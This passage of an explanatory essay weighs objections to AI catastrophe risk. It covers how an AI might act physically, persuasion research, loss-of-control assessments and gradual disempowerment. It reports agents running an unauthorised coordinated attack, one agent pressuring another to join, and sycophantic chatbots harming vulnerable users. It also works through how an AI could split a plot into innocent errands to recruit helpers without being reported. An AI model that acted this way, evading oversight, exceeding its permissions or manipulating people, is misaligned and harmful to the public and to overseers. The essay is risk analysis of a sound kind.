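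This route depends on what the AI can reach. The review lists three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI has access to, and which actions it is permitted to take. An agent that answers customers' questions about refunds has few opportunities to hurt anyone, but the same model would have many more if it ran a company's cloud servers. Even with access to a network, an intruder may not know enough about a particular plant to do much damage, and staff can sometimes switch to manual controls.

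Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. But they are slower to adopt it where reliability is essential, because they have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, and attackers don't need one. This includes most places where software moves heavy machinery. Companies also gain from giving their agents more access and permissions, so competition may weaken restrictions on access that look strong in theory.

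### Money and paid helpers

An AI that only produces text could hire people to do physical work for it. In a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2022, a powerful AI emails an order to one of the many firms that make biological material, then bribes or persuades a person who doesn't know an AI is involved to do the remaining work by hand.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines powerful AI as more than a "smart thing you talk to", with every interface that a person working remotely has, including audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Many managers use little more than these to direct workers in warehouses or on building sites, and an AI could do the same.

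AI systems can already do some of the steps between producing text and causing physical harm. Smith told Shapira that agents now set up shell companies and websites when people instruct them to. The UK AI Security Institute tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on the steps an AI would need to copy itself and keep running. They did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps. Identity checks were a particular obstacle, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models couldn't reliably pass the ones required to open a cloud computing account. Banks and suppliers of dangerous materials can make similar checks.

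Helpers are also a risk to whoever hires them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI approaches strangers about an obviously criminal job, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of going to the police. If it approaches 100 people, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an AI asked 100 people to help it cause harm, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Approaching more people makes the AI more likely to find a helper but also more likely to be reported. It would do much better to divide the job into errands that look innocent, such as collecting a parcel or renting a room, because most people would accept those and few would see anything to report.

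Smith argued in 2023 that if someone would release a bioweapon for money, some zealot would eventually pay them to do it, with or without AI. This is a good argument for securing the weapons, but it has less force against a plan made of innocent errands, where nobody has to agree to anything terrible. Such a plan requires organizing hundreds of people who don't know about one another, and few people have the patience for that.

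### Advice to people who already mean harm

An AI can also contribute knowledge to a person's existing plan by answering questions, while the person does everything physical. Smith's search-engine argument applies most directly here, and it was reasonable when he made it. He hoped that terrorists would rely on chatbots, because a chatbot's mistakes might blow them up.

A search engine finds existing pages, but it is much less help to someone whose experiment has failed for no obvious reason. Experts solve such problems with knowledge they have picked up in the laboratory. On Noahpinion, Smith cites a difficult test of this kind of troubleshooting in virology. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outscored them with 43.8%, though it still got most of the questions wrong, which leaves some room for Smith's hope.

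Test scores don't show that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon, so researchers look for more direct evidence by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early studies found little or no benefit from AI, though they were small and soon out of date. A later study found that models without safeguards helped substantially. These studies use harmless substitute tasks because the real ones could break national security laws or international treaties.

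The obstacles that remain are mostly physical. An attacker has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how much these barriers still hinder novices. Several developers added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner. These safeguards block many dangerous requests, but people sometimes get around them. They are least effective on models that anyone can download and run privately, since the company can't recall those models or see what people ask.

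### Automated laboratories and robots

If machines did the laboratory work, the physical obstacles would shrink. Smith's greatest fear is that a terrorist will strip the safeguards from an AI agent, have it design new viruses, and then have it take control of automated laboratories to make them. The AI would do the design and production, and the human would supply only the intent.

Researchers have demonstrated separate parts of this for beneficial purposes. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used AI to design the complete genetic instructions for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked when people built and tested them. These viruses pose no direct threat to humans. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, they are also more than 90% similar to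 existing viruses. AI agents can also operate some laboratory equipment and specialised biological software, which lets people with less training use both.

The weak point is the distance between a design and something that works. AI-generated designs in biology often fail, so someone has to build and test them. A virus that spread easily among people would also be far harder to test, at least in secret, than one that infects bacteria in a dish. When Smith put his scenario to GPT-5.2, it gave much the same answer: AI speeds up the work but doesn't yet replace experiments. (It soon stopped answering, because the topic had triggered its safeguards.)

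Some specialists think Smith exaggerates the danger. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, agrees with one of them, Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and develops AI systems for designing proteins. Smith admits he isn't a biologist and says good evidence that such a virus is hard to engineer would lower his estimate. But he doubts that laboratories everywhere will insist on keeping people involved when full automation is faster and cheaper.

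Smith's claim about robots has held up worst. In 2023 he wrote that a language model could tell a human to do things but had no way to tell a robot. Google announced PaLM-E, a language model that guides a robot, the same month he published the essay, and several companies have since released models that turn plain-language instructions into robot movements. Robots are still limited. As of early 2026, leading AI systems had trouble reasoning about physical space, and Smith described robotics as "fairly rudimentary".

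### What AI still needs people for

The arguments above don't answer a better version of the means objection, which is that AI needs people even if its text can cause harm. People generate the electricity that data centres run on, mine and refine the minerals, make the chips, and replace the parts that break, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

Smith writes on Noahpinion that before an AI could do without people, it would have to control mining and mineral processing, chipmaking, data centre construction and robot manufacturing. It would need all of these, because lacking any one would eventually stop the others. Smith expects AI to depend on people "for years to come", and thinks it also needs technical improvements, such as a long memory, before it could survive on its own.

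An AI's dependence on human workers is a strong reason to doubt that it could exterminate humanity soon and keep running afterwards. It is a weaker reason to expect safety, because it deters only a system that wants to keep running. Some of the Hugging Face agents were willing to ruin their own runs for the group, and a human terrorist who uses an AI doesn't care whether the AI survives. Dependence on workers doesn't rule out a takeover either. An AI that controlled people's money, communications or food could keep them alive and working in mines and power stations, as human rulers have often done.

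People also depend on software, and increasingly on software that AI writes. Smith gives the example of farming. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on code, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. An AI could stop the machines with a malicious update, or by breaking in and wiping their programs, and Smith thinks people would begin to starve within a few weeks. The idea is at least as old as E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live in separate rooms where a vast machine looks after them, and most of them die when it fails.

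A few weeks is probably too short, because the world stores several months' worth of grain, though machines also have to mill and deliver it. The damage would depend on how quickly people could repair the code, and Smith worries that in ten years too few people will be able to. He cites a randomized trial by Anthropic in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had done minutes earlier. The effect is real, but a small study of one library can't show whether programmers in general will lose their skills.

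Smith doesn't rank this worry very high, because no company has a monopoly on AI. If one system sabotaged the tractors, farmers could ask another to fix them. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) relies on the same defence in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, where he expects people to have comparably powerful AIs on their side.

This hope is sensible, but it depends on the other systems helping. Nearly all the agents in contact with the group during the Hugging Face attack joined in, though most were copies of one model, so this may be weak evidence of how a rival company's AI would behave. The attack does suggest that two independent systems would be a better safeguard than a thousand copies of one. Smith acknowledges that AIs might collude, or that a rogue system might lock people out so that no other AI could reach the damaged machines.

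### Two judgements about loss of control

Two prominent assessments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how close AI is to escaping human control. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and published on 3 February (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The other is an essay that Amodei published on 12 September.

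The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It concludes that current systems show early signs of the necessary abilities "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". An AI would need to hide what it was doing, carry out long plans, and keep going while people tried to stop it, all at once in the real world. Researchers had seen crude versions of these abilities in laboratories, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Experts disagree about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch it in time.

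That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still cited it in September 2026, alongside a similar list of abilities AI would have to improve. By then, OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack for days without permission, which went further than the laboratory examples.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), starts from that attack. He accepts that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for its instructions. He fears that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a large number of computers that an intruder secretly controls. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown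 in AI development*, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported the warning the same day.

The two assessments are compatible, since one describes AI systems up to late 2025 and the other is a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the length of task agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate simply continued, the growth over Amodei's period would be

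2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 times after 6 months, and 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times after 12

An agent that could work alone for a day could then work alone for two or three. That gain seems too small to account for the difference between one company's servers and the whole internet. Amodei expects a larger gain because he believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly by helping to build its own successors. A large group can also do things that none of its members could do alone.

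Much of the forecast depends on the botnet being "persistent." METR thought that the AI agents of early 2026 couldn't have kept even a small rogue deployment running against a serious effort to shut it down. A botnet across the internet would face that effort from thousands of organizations at once, some with capable AI of their own, but it would also have far more places to hide than one company's network offers. Amodei's figure is for financial damage, but hospitals, water companies and food suppliers use the same internet. People could always disconnect the infected computers, but for a few days or weeks they would have to do without whatever those computers had been running.

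## How well AI persuades people, and what a takeover would need from persuasion

Amodei's botnet would take over computers without anyone's cooperation. But an AI that needs somebody to carry a parcel, sign a contract or leave a safeguard switched off has to get that person to cooperate. It could pay them, trick them or try to change their mind. Researchers have run many experiments, most of them about politics, to measure how well AI changes people's minds.

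### AI against human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people each debate online for about ten minutes with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

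GPT-4 with personal details did best. Compared with human opponents who had no such details, it raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the other side by 81.2%. If GPT-4 and a human were equally good, the odds that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

The 64% figure leaves out ties and isn't the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed. GPT-4's average advantage was about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

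Without personal details, GPT-4 wasn't reliably more persuasive than a human. The paper originally reported that the details themselves gave GPT-4 a significant advantage, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The experiment was too small to settle whether the details helped.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader pushed the wrong answer, the figures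 were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Some quiz takers would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the ten-point gap is more informative than either figure. Unlike the human persuaders, Claude lost influence over repeated interactions.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. But it had few studies to combine, and the results depended heavily on the model and the setting.

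Newer models have out-persuaded much stronger opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

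| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap a little. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

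In the experiment, strangers typed to each other, and nobody could paste in prepared answers. It provides little evidence about how persuasive an AI would be compared with a trusted friend or a salesperson in the same room.

### Facts, true and false

An AI's ability to learn and exploit each person's weak points, which people often worry about, so far seems to matter much less than the amount of information it can produce. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle,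 Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Extra training can also make a model more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of one small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. So a persuasive AI doesn't have to come from a big company that can monitor its use.

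The more facts a model offered, the less accurate they tended to be. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. But listeners are poor at spotting them. In the experiment with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

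Rand also worked on a study of real elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

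These shifts are large for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising changes less than one vote in a hundred. Rand says in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one person in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote. The chatbots may have done worse in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates. The largest shift came from about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed legalizing psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people have fixed opinions.

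### From opinions to actions

Moving a slider from 40 to 53 takes almost no effort, and nobody else needs to know about it. Acting on the new opinion takes time or money, or carries some risk, and a person can sincerely agree with an argument but be unwilling to act on it. A takeover would depend on what people did, so the experiments that measured behaviour are more relevant than those that measured opinions.

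In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

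The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

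In the study with the debaters, the researchers also let people give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The donations were real money, but they were small sums that people had just earned in the same study. No experiment has tested whether an AI could talk ordinary people into risking their jobs or their freedom, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

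The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children were no more generous with a new bonus about four and a half months later. This is reassuring about campaigns that need people to stay convinced for years, but less so about single acts, such as opening a door, because regretting them the next day doesn't undo them.

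### People harmed by conversations with chatbots

Ordinary use of chatbots appears to have seriously harmed some people. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) collected cases from research, news reports and lawsuits. One man with no history of mental illness came to believe he was living in a simulated world. A woman with a severe illness became convinced that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. A Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, which she blamed on his intense relationship with one of its chatbots. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* mentions an elderly man from New Jersey who set out for New York to meet a chatbot he took for a real woman. He fell while rushing for his train and later died.

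OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

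Neither the cases nor the percentages show how much harm chatbots cause. OpenAI's figures count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Psychiatric Times calls its evidence anecdotal and says nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. A court may reject a lawsuit's allegations.

The persuasion experiments make it more plausible that chatbots contribute to some of these cases, because people randomly assigned to conversations changed their beliefs. A related experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used chatbot persuasion to make 955 people less confident in conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. But a short conversation with a survey participant is very different from months of conversation with someone who is unwell, which nobody could deliberately test in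 an experiment.

A chatbot can do this kind of harm without any wish to hurt people. Psychiatric Times blames the way companies design chatbots to keep users engaged, which makes the chatbots too ready to agree. That can be dangerous when, for example, a user believes the neighbours are spying on them. This is another case of misspecification, because a user's approval is a poor measure of what is good for that user. Talk alone may already have contributed to scattered individual deaths, but that is far from the catastrophe that the means objection is about.

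### Influence campaigns

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory, where governments and their agents have used chatbots to influence the public. Since 2024, OpenAI has banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence operations. Its August 2024 report, *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, describes an operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some about the American presidential election. Most of the posts OpenAI found received few or no likes, shares or comments. Hackenburg and colleagues mention more recent reports of covert campaigns that use AI to converse by text with members of the public.

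AI makes the writing cheaper, but campaign operators still need people to read it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same problem. Their participants were paid to spend several minutes talking to an AI about politics, and it isn't clear how many people would do so unpaid. However, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects, and more successful ones might have gone undetected.

### The AI-box games

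People sometimes cite role-plays from 2002 as evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. In each, Yudkowsky played an AI trapped in a box and communicated by text for two hours with a person playing the gatekeeper, who could release it. The gatekeepers knew that the imaginary AI was dangerous, and it had nothing of real value to offer them, but at least two of them let it out, according to The Spectator.

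The games show that someone who expects to refuse may change their mind, but they show little else. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check why the gatekeepers gave in. They were volunteers in a game, and nobody would die if they lost. In his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky wrote that he later played three more games for larger stakes, won the first and lost the other two. We can't infer from a handful of games, all with the same person playing the AI, how often an AI would succeed against trained staff who needed a colleague's approval to open the box.

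The question has also become less important in practice, because developers now routinely connect AI agents to the internet themselves.

### Persuading everyone or persuading a few

An AI that wanted a whole country to accept its rule would have to change millions of people's minds and keep them changed while its opponents used AI to argue the other side. The experiments give little reason to think that current systems could do this. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the effects of repeated conversations might accumulate and last even if the effect of a single conversation fades, but this hasn't been tested.

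Finding a few helpers is a different task, and average effects are a poor guide to it. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. A politician who needs half the electorate might be equally happy with either result, but an AI looking for accomplices would much prefer the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI asks strangers to help with something obviously criminal. One in 1,000 agrees, one in 100 reports the request, and the others ignore it. If it approaches 5,000 people independently, the chance of finding at least one helper is

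1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

So even a very poor persuader will almost certainly find someone if it can keep asking. But about 50 of the 5,000 will report it, and the order matters. Of the people who react at all, ten report the request for every one who agrees to help. The chance that a helper comes before the first report is therefore

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) = 1/11 ≈ 9%

Choosing whom to ask could help the AI much more than becoming more persuasive. If twice as many people agreed and just as many reported it, the chance would rise only to 2/12, or about 17%. The petition experiments suggest that AI is best at getting people to act when they already sympathize with the cause. If the AI could find people who were ten times as likely to help and a tenth as likely to report it, the chance would be 10/11, or about 91%.

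The helpers might also be people the AI already works with. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals could try to persuade the people who audit it. There are few auditors, and they may come to rely on the AI's explanations, but they also have more reason than anyone to be suspicious. Some helpers might be other AIs. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent overcame another's objection by writing "GO" and setting a deadline.

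### Whether early failures would raise the alarm

The 9% figure supports Smith's argument that a rogue chatbot's smaller misdeeds would put people on guard. On Noahpinion, he imagined such a chatbot telling people to bet all their money on GameStop shares or cut off a leg. In the calculation above, the first report comes after about 100 approaches on average, long before the AI can expect to find a helper.

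But the calculation treats the first report as the end of the plan, and in reality somebody has to believe the report and act on it. Suppose the police receive many hoaxes and start a serious investigation only after ten reports. The chance that the AI finds at least one helper before the tenth report is

1 − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 61%

An AI could also send all 5,000 messages in the same minute. By the end of the day it would probably have about five helpers and 50 reports against it, and success would depend on whether the helpers could finish before investigators found them. Investigators would find it much harder to stop a job that takes an hour than one that takes six months in a laboratory.

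The result changes completely if the request looks harmless. Suppose the AI offers to pay people to collect a parcel, one in five agrees, and only one in 10,000 finds the offer suspicious enough to report. The chance of finding a helper before the first report is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.0001) ≈ 99.95%

Even if the plan needs 20 such errands, the chance of filling all of them before anyone reports anything is 0.9995²⁰, or about 99%. With the criminal request, the chance of finding just two helpers before the first report is (1/11)², or less than 1%. The AI would still face checks by banks and suppliers of dangerous materials, and those checks don't depend on the errand runners noticing anything.

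Smith's argument also assumes that people who have heard about one failure will resist the next attempt. A specific warning can help them do so. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded people less when a short message first told them it was biased against their side. Knowing only that the speaker is an AI seems to make little difference. In the experiment on conspiracy theories, the conversations worked equally well whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as a human expert.

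Something like Smith's first step has already happened. Chatbots have given people dangerous advice, newspapers have reported it and families have sued. Character.AI promised new protections for minors after the lawsuits, but Psychiatric Times found that harmful chatbots remained on its site. People have become warier of such conversations, which would help if a rogue AI tried the same thing again, but not if it posed as an unfamiliar courier company and politely emailed someone an offer of £40 to move a box across town.

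## How catastrophe could happen without an AI that wants it

A catastrophe doesn't require an AI with a reason to cause one, contrary to the premise of the motive objection. A person with their own motive could run the same fake courier company with an AI's help. People can also gradually hand over work and authority to machines until they can't take them back, or do damage by acting on a machine's answers.

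### When a person supplies the motive

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen, who has covered technology for nearly 20 years, responded that he worries less about AI killing everyone than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". The danger he describes can be set out in steps:

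1. Some people want to kill or dominate large numbers of others.
2. Most of them fail because they lack the skill or can't find enough helpers.
3. AI can supply the skill and take the place of the helpers.
4. So some people who would have failed will succeed, whatever the AI itself wants.

The second step applies to rulers as well as terrorists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or let someone else overthrow him. Machines that always obeyed would remove this limit. The third step already partly holds for skill, since a 2025 model outscored virologists on questions about laboratory problems, but physical obstacles remain.

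This argument doesn't depend on what machines want, so it fully answers the claim that a catastrophe requires a hostile AI. It may not answer the worry about takeover. Franzen thinks misuse is the greater danger, and he may be right, but that wouldn't reduce the risk from an AI with its own goals. If misuse had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and such an AI had a 3% chance, misuse would deserve more attention, but the other risk would still be 3%.

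Franzen therefore needs a separate reason to dismiss takeover. His main one is that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". He is inferring good values from intelligence, but under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't imply good values. His other reason, that people would have powerful AIs on their side, holds only if those AIs help. He therefore mostly changes the subject from takeover to something else, although that subject matters too.

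The two dangers also overlap. Suppose a general orders thousands of agents to seize a government's computer networks and stop anyone from taking them back. The general supplied the motive, but agents that are good at resisting everyone else might be hard for the general to switch off.

Remedies for one danger can make the other worse. An AI that does whatever its user says has no agenda of its own, but it would also carry out the general's terrible orders. To refuse them and stop the general, an AI needs values of its own that sometimes override a person's instructions, and developers can't yet check those values reliably.

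### How economies and states could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process, in which nobody orders a catastrophe. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

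In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns a wage too. If AI did all the work, companies would have no reason to pay the workers or the customer.

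Suppose a country's yearly income is 100 units, and workers receive 60 while the owners of land, machines and shares receive 40. Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large and wages fall to 2% of it. The country would be richer than ever by the usual measures, but workers would receive 20 units, a third of what they had, and owners would receive 980.

In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems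 and no single defining event.

Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where they think the need for an educated population helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. They also cite countries that live on oil revenue, where governments tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Profits from AI could make governments less responsive for the same reason.

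The oil comparison suggests that democracy could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, an ideology that killed all its followers would have died with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. An ideology that AI systems wrote and passed to one another wouldn't have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that spreads through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other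 companies' models.

None of this requires anyone to want the result, because competition can produce it. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other has people check every decision and grows by 7%. The careful company's share of their combined business after 30 years is

1.07³⁰ / (1.07³⁰ + 1.10³⁰) ≈ 30%

After 100 years it is about 6%. The careful company has grown every year and done nothing wrong, but most of the industry now runs without human checks. Expectations alone can speed this up. A student who thinks AI will soon do a radiologist's job may not train for it, which leaves fewer people who could take the work back.

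### Slow declines and sudden collapses

A slow decline can also end abruptly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The disruptions might include cyberattacks, manipulation, job losses and a loss of trust in institutions.

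A healthy society might recover from a two-week power cut, but the same power cut could be disastrous in a country where hospitals had lost their backup staff, nobody believed official announcements and hackers had already emptied many people's bank accounts. The power cut might be caused by a storm, with no motive behind it. Kasirzadeh argues that the harms people usually file under AI ethics, such as disinformation and surveillance, could together threaten civilization, so the common division between "social" and "existential" risks is too sharp.

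Christiano describes both a slow failure and a sudden one in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slow one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A person's stated satisfaction is easier to measure than how well their life is going, and reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime. Police forces that used AI to reduce reported crime might therefore end up suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. People would correct such problems for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to see what needed correcting.

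This is misspecification on the scale of a whole society. Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems try to do what people want, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if each system carried out its instructions.

In Christiano's sudden failure, some of the AI systems scheme to gain influence, and they stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from widespread failures of automation. His essay as a whole is therefore not an example of catastrophe without a hostile AI, although many readers remember it that way. It also suggests how the dangers could combine, since a society that has already handed most of its work to machines is much easier to take over.

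### Whether owners, voters and courts would respond

The most detailed objection to gradual disempowerment is that people will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners, who can have other AIs invest it for them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Only dozens of people lead the main countries and AI companies. If their AIs were truthful, these leaders would know they were about to lose power and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it.

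On this view, a few people would probably hold enormous power, rather than everyone losing it. According to a guess in the notes, complete disempowerment in a world with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* could reply that owning something doesn't mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king can't decide how to spend it. Similarly, shareholders might still own companies but no longer understand how they work. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisers who "manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

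These replies are only partly convincing. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it, and Charles I was executed. Christiano's dishonest advisers are misaligned AIs, which the objection excludes by assumption. So the notes seem right that complete disempowerment is hard to explain if every leader has a truthful AI. But people who own no shares and lead no country would still depend on the generosity of those who do.

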